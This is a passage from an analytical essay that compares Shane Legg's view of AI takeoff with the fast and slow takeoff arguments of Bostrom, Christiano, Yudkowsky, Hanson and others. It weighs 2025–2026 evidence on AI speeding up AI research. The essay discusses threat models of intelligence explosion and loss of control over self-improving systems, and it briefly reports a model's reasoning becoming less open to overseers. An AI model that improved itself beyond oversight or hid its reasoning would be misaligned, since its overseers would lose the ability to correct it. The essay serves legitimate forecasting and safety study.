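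Still, the 2026 answer is more precise. In 2011 Legg named one possible obstacle, diminishing returns from computing power. The report lists several more, most of them practical or social, along with what might counter each. It also gives a rough growth rate for effective compute. The case for "impossible" is now weaker, because a limit on one machine's intelligence no longer rules out superintelligence if many machines can work together. The case for "very fast" now depends more specifically on a loop that can test its own improvements and doesn't spend most of its time waiting.

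The authors still don't know how much additional intelligence each round of improvement would produce, roughly what p represents in the toy model. They propose looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", formulas that would predict from the early rounds when progress will level off. The curves for 0.9 and 1.1 suggest that the early measurements would have to be very accurate.

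## How Legg's view compares with fast and slow takeoff

Legg left the speed of takeoff open, but others have argued for definite answers since at least 2008. Most of them argue for either a fast or a slow takeoff, though they don't all define those terms the same way.

### Two meanings of "slow"

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a machine takes to get from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

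Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed a test that uses the world economy instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate. If that happened between 2030 and 2034, and output doubled again by 2035, Christiano would call the takeoff slow, although it took only five years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

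Anything faster than Christiano's slow takeoff would be almost unprecedented. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists only two apparent cases in which the world economy doubled without first doubling over a period up to four times as long. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records for that period are sparse.

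Legg's few remarks about timing fall between moderate and slow takeoff by Bostrom's durations. In 2025 he mentioned a decade or two for superintelligence, but that period could end within a few years of full AGI, so the label depends partly on the stage from which takeoff is measured. Christiano's test is harder to apply because Legg's intervals concern machine capabilities rather than economic output.

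### One machine or many contributors

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated AI takeoff on a blog. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought that progress comes from many small innovations, which spread between projects, so no one project would get far ahead. He also expected the first human-level machines to be uploads, or software copies of human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats this as less likely now, because machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. But Hanson's point about shared progress doesn't depend on uploads.

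Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reduced the dispute to one quantity, the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI spends thought on improving its own hardware or algorithms, and the improvement gives it more thought to spend. Yudkowsky compared this with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. He described three cases:

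- Fizzle, with k below 1. Each gain costs exponentially more work than the last. If 1,000 units of work return only the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.91 units, then reinvesting those units raises the return by less than 0.01.
- Combustion, with k slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the world's thinking, and growth speeds up smoothly. No single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description.
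- Explosion, with k well above 1. An AI rewrites its software or gets hold of far more hardware, and the gains pay for further gains before anyone has to build a chip factory.

Legg said in 2011 that self-improvement could be very fast or impossible, which covers the first and last cases. Combustion is the closest to his later talk of years and decades. Combustion is slow only by comparison, since Hanson had predicted that the world economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year.

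Yudkowsky's main evidence for an explosion was human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that better brains did not become exponentially harder to find. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to upgrade their brains. An AI could upgrade its own, so Yudkowsky expected its growth to be much steeper. This is decent evidence against AI progress fizzling out below the human level, but weaker evidence about what happens above it, because evolution hasn't produced anything smarter than humans.

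In Yudkowsky's illustration of an explosion, the AI first improves itself enormously, then becomes able to predict the structures of proteins, and uses the proteins it designs to build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction in 2020, and it was a specialised program that couldn't improve itself. At least one feat that Yudkowsky had placed after the explosion therefore came well before it, as the slow camp would expect.

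Legg's view doesn't fully match either fast or slow takeoff. He disagreed with the usual account of fast takeoff when he told Kruel that a human team would probably scale up the first AGI. But in a review of Bostrom's book, Hanson doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. That objection applies to Legg's view too, because a team working on its own machine is still a single project.

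The 2026 report that Legg co-signed comes somewhat closer to Hanson's view by including groups of agents among its pathways. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) go further in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, where they expect the next intelligence explosion to be social, like earlier major transitions in the history of life. They think AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more than any one model. Legg is managing editor of the platform that published their essay, but that isn't evidence he agrees with it.

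### Does human scaling make takeoff slow?

Even if people do the first part of the work, takeoff won't necessarily go at a human pace. Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor shows why. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor a few inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled. After the last pull, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

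Legg's human team could likewise scale up its AGI for years, with a useful but limited gain each time, until the machine became good enough at research to sustain its own improvement. The human stage would then have delayed a fast takeoff without making it slow. The uranium example shows only that slow, deliberate steps can lead to a fast process, and Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing that AI must behave like uranium.

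Bostrom made the same point more directly in his model. He treated the rate of improvement as the effort that goes into a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. The "crossover" is his term for the point where the system itself starts to supply most of that effort. In his illustration, as in Legg's view, the machine passes human level before it reaches the crossover. Bostrom still concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

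Progress after human level could be slower if developers have already used up the easy gains from scaling. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, one participant doubted that cheap hardware and unread human text would still be available when a machine reached human level, since its builders would have used them to get there. That objection, from the decade before large language models, now looks right. Developers train their best models on enormous computing clusters and much of the public internet, so a good deal of the scaling that Legg placed after human level now comes before it. The remaining gains depend on how fast companies can build more computing power and on what new research finds.

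### How long the passage takes

Christiano argues for a slow takeoff on the grounds that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build. Someone will therefore build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. That AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the more powerful one. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is mostly about the period before powerful AGI exists.

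He would probably tell Legg that by the time any team scales up a human-level AGI, weaker systems will already have changed the economy and the way people do research.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this online in September 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* contrasts Christiano's continuous ramp with Yudkowsky's sudden "phase change". Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI will have predecessors, but denied that a predecessor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of what human brains have but no space programme. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies constantly select for it. This seems a good answer for abilities that companies can measure and sell, but a weaker one for abilities that nobody was looking for.

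Yudkowsky also thought world output was a poor warning sign, because regulators and slow institutions could keep growth near its usual rate until a superintelligence went around them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), agree that institutions absorb new technology slowly, but they expect the effects of AI to spread over decades, as those of electricity did, which leaves time to respond. They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at tasks like forecasting elections, where chance limits how well anyone can do.

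That last claim is a partial reply to Legg's comparison of brains with data centres. A data centre with millions of times a brain's power supply may still predict an election only slightly better than a good forecaster. But AI research, the task that matters most for takeoff, has no such obvious limit.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), objects to the last step in Legg's sequence, where the machine improves itself. An intelligence explosion needs growth that keeps accelerating for a long time, and Thorstad thinks its defenders haven't given nearly enough evidence for such a strong claim. One of his reasons is that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example at chess. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings rise by a fixed number of points each time a player's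 odds of winning multiply by a given factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so it is hard for Thorstad or his opponents to settle the dispute this way.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, answered the question that Legg had declined to answer. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he gave a probability of "epsilon (essentially zero)" that a human-level AGI would make itself massively superhuman within hours or days, and 1% that it would do so in under five years. He reasoned that a mind can't become much more intelligent by introspection, because it has to try things in the world and see what works. The forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes the same objection more bluntly, saying that science and engineering projects don't happen over hours or days.

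Littman's reason supports his near-zero answer for hours much better than his 1% for five years. AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers, and five years is enough time for a great many experiments. He also expected the last five years before human-level AI to be "pretty boring", which was a bad prediction if minimal AGI arrives around 2028.

Marcus Hutter, Legg's supervisor and one of his co-authors in 2026, asked what it would mean for intelligence to explode. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) he separated an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think the same thoughts ever faster. If a society of simulated people sped up together, its members would notice only that the outside world had slowed down, while outsiders would see the society race ahead. He also considered whether intelligence has an upper limit, which would eventually end any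 explosion.

Hutter's distinction makes Legg's phrase "scale up" ambiguous. The universal measure in Legg's thesis counts an agent's steps, not the seconds between them, so a machine that made the same choices a million times faster would get the same score, though it would be far more useful and more dangerous. A team that bought more hardware could therefore cause a very abrupt speed explosion without making its machine any more intelligent by Legg's definition.

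### How sure anyone can be

How confident people are doesn't depend on which camp they are in. Littman was almost certain of the slow view. By 2021 Yudkowsky was close to certain that no four-year doubling would come first, although in 2013 he had written that nobody understood cognitive algorithms well enough to make predictions like Fermi's. Christiano argues for a slow takeoff but still gives a fast one about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

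Legg is closest to Christiano here, but he gives no number. That was reasonable in 2011, when no AI system could contribute much to AI research and there was nothing to measure, but it is a bit less reasonable now.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without new chips. Their key quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research and r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last.

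Suppose the amount of research that AI can do rises in proportion to software efficiency. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before and progress keeps speeding up, but if r is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer and progress slows down. (In the earlier toy model, p would be 2 − 1/r.) Eth and Davidson concluded from past progress in algorithms that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also thought that developers might find ways around long training runs and costly experiments. Theirs is the best quantitative case for a fast takeoff driven by software, but it assumes that AI already does all the research.

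In its November 2026 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

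If progress doubled and AI caused most of the increase, AI's added help accounts for between a quarter and a half of current progress on these tasks. This fits the gradual takeoff described in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, where early AIs speed up research a little and later ones do most of it. It is also strong evidence against the view that AI contributes nothing important to AI research until it reaches human level.

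A doubling of the pace doesn't show that the feedback loop will run away. AI might have doubled the pace once by taking over most of the coding, and then add little more until it could choose research directions well. Several measurements over the next year or two would be much more informative than one. The loop should also work best on well-specified tasks, because developers can easily tell whether a model has improved at them.

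The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treated similar evidence as a reason to expect very fast progress. Its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported its writers' unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast adds little independent support to METR's finding.

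These forecasts conflict sharply with Legg's intervals. He gave minimal AGI even odds of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. On the AI Futures Project's numbers, machines could well pass both stages by the end of 2027. Legg gave his intervals in December 2025, before METR's assessment, and might choose shorter ones today.

### What happens to the 2011 sequence

Legg's 2011 sequence is wrong if read strictly. Its last step is AI doing a significant part of the work of improving AI, but this was already happening by September 2026, when nobody had yet built an AGI by Legg's standard.

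Legg's sequence holds up better as a claim about who is mainly responsible for progress. Anthropic's progress on METR's tasks might fall by up to half without AI's added help, but it would probably fall much further without people, who still set the goals, allocate the computers and decide which results to trust. The crossover in Bostrom's sense may not have happened yet. So the evidence mostly blurs Legg's sequence by removing the clean boundary between human work and machine work.

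Without that boundary, people can't count on a period of slow progress in which to study a human-level machine. If AI already does much of the research when minimal AGI arrives, progress will be fast from the start, and a team that wants time to study its machine will have to slow down on purpose.

### Legg on pace and safety in September 2026

Legg addressed slowing down when Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which Constantin reported he runs with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. The institute publishes essays about a world with AGI and states that they aren't Google's official view. Its launch essay's concerns include "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems". In one of the first essays, the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in how openly it reasons.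 Shah and Dragan thought the industry could keep building more capable models if it designed transparency into them.

In an interview with the *Financial Times*, Legg said that progress was very fast and warned that safety must keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow its releases of frontier models without pausing them. Legg called the idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", and according to 凤凰网, he added that people still needed to discuss seriously how to do it.

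This was cautious support for slower releases, which would give governments and other companies more time to adapt. That time matters most if Christiano is right that weaker systems change the world first. Slower releases would help less with an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, because a company can use a model for its own research for months before releasing it.
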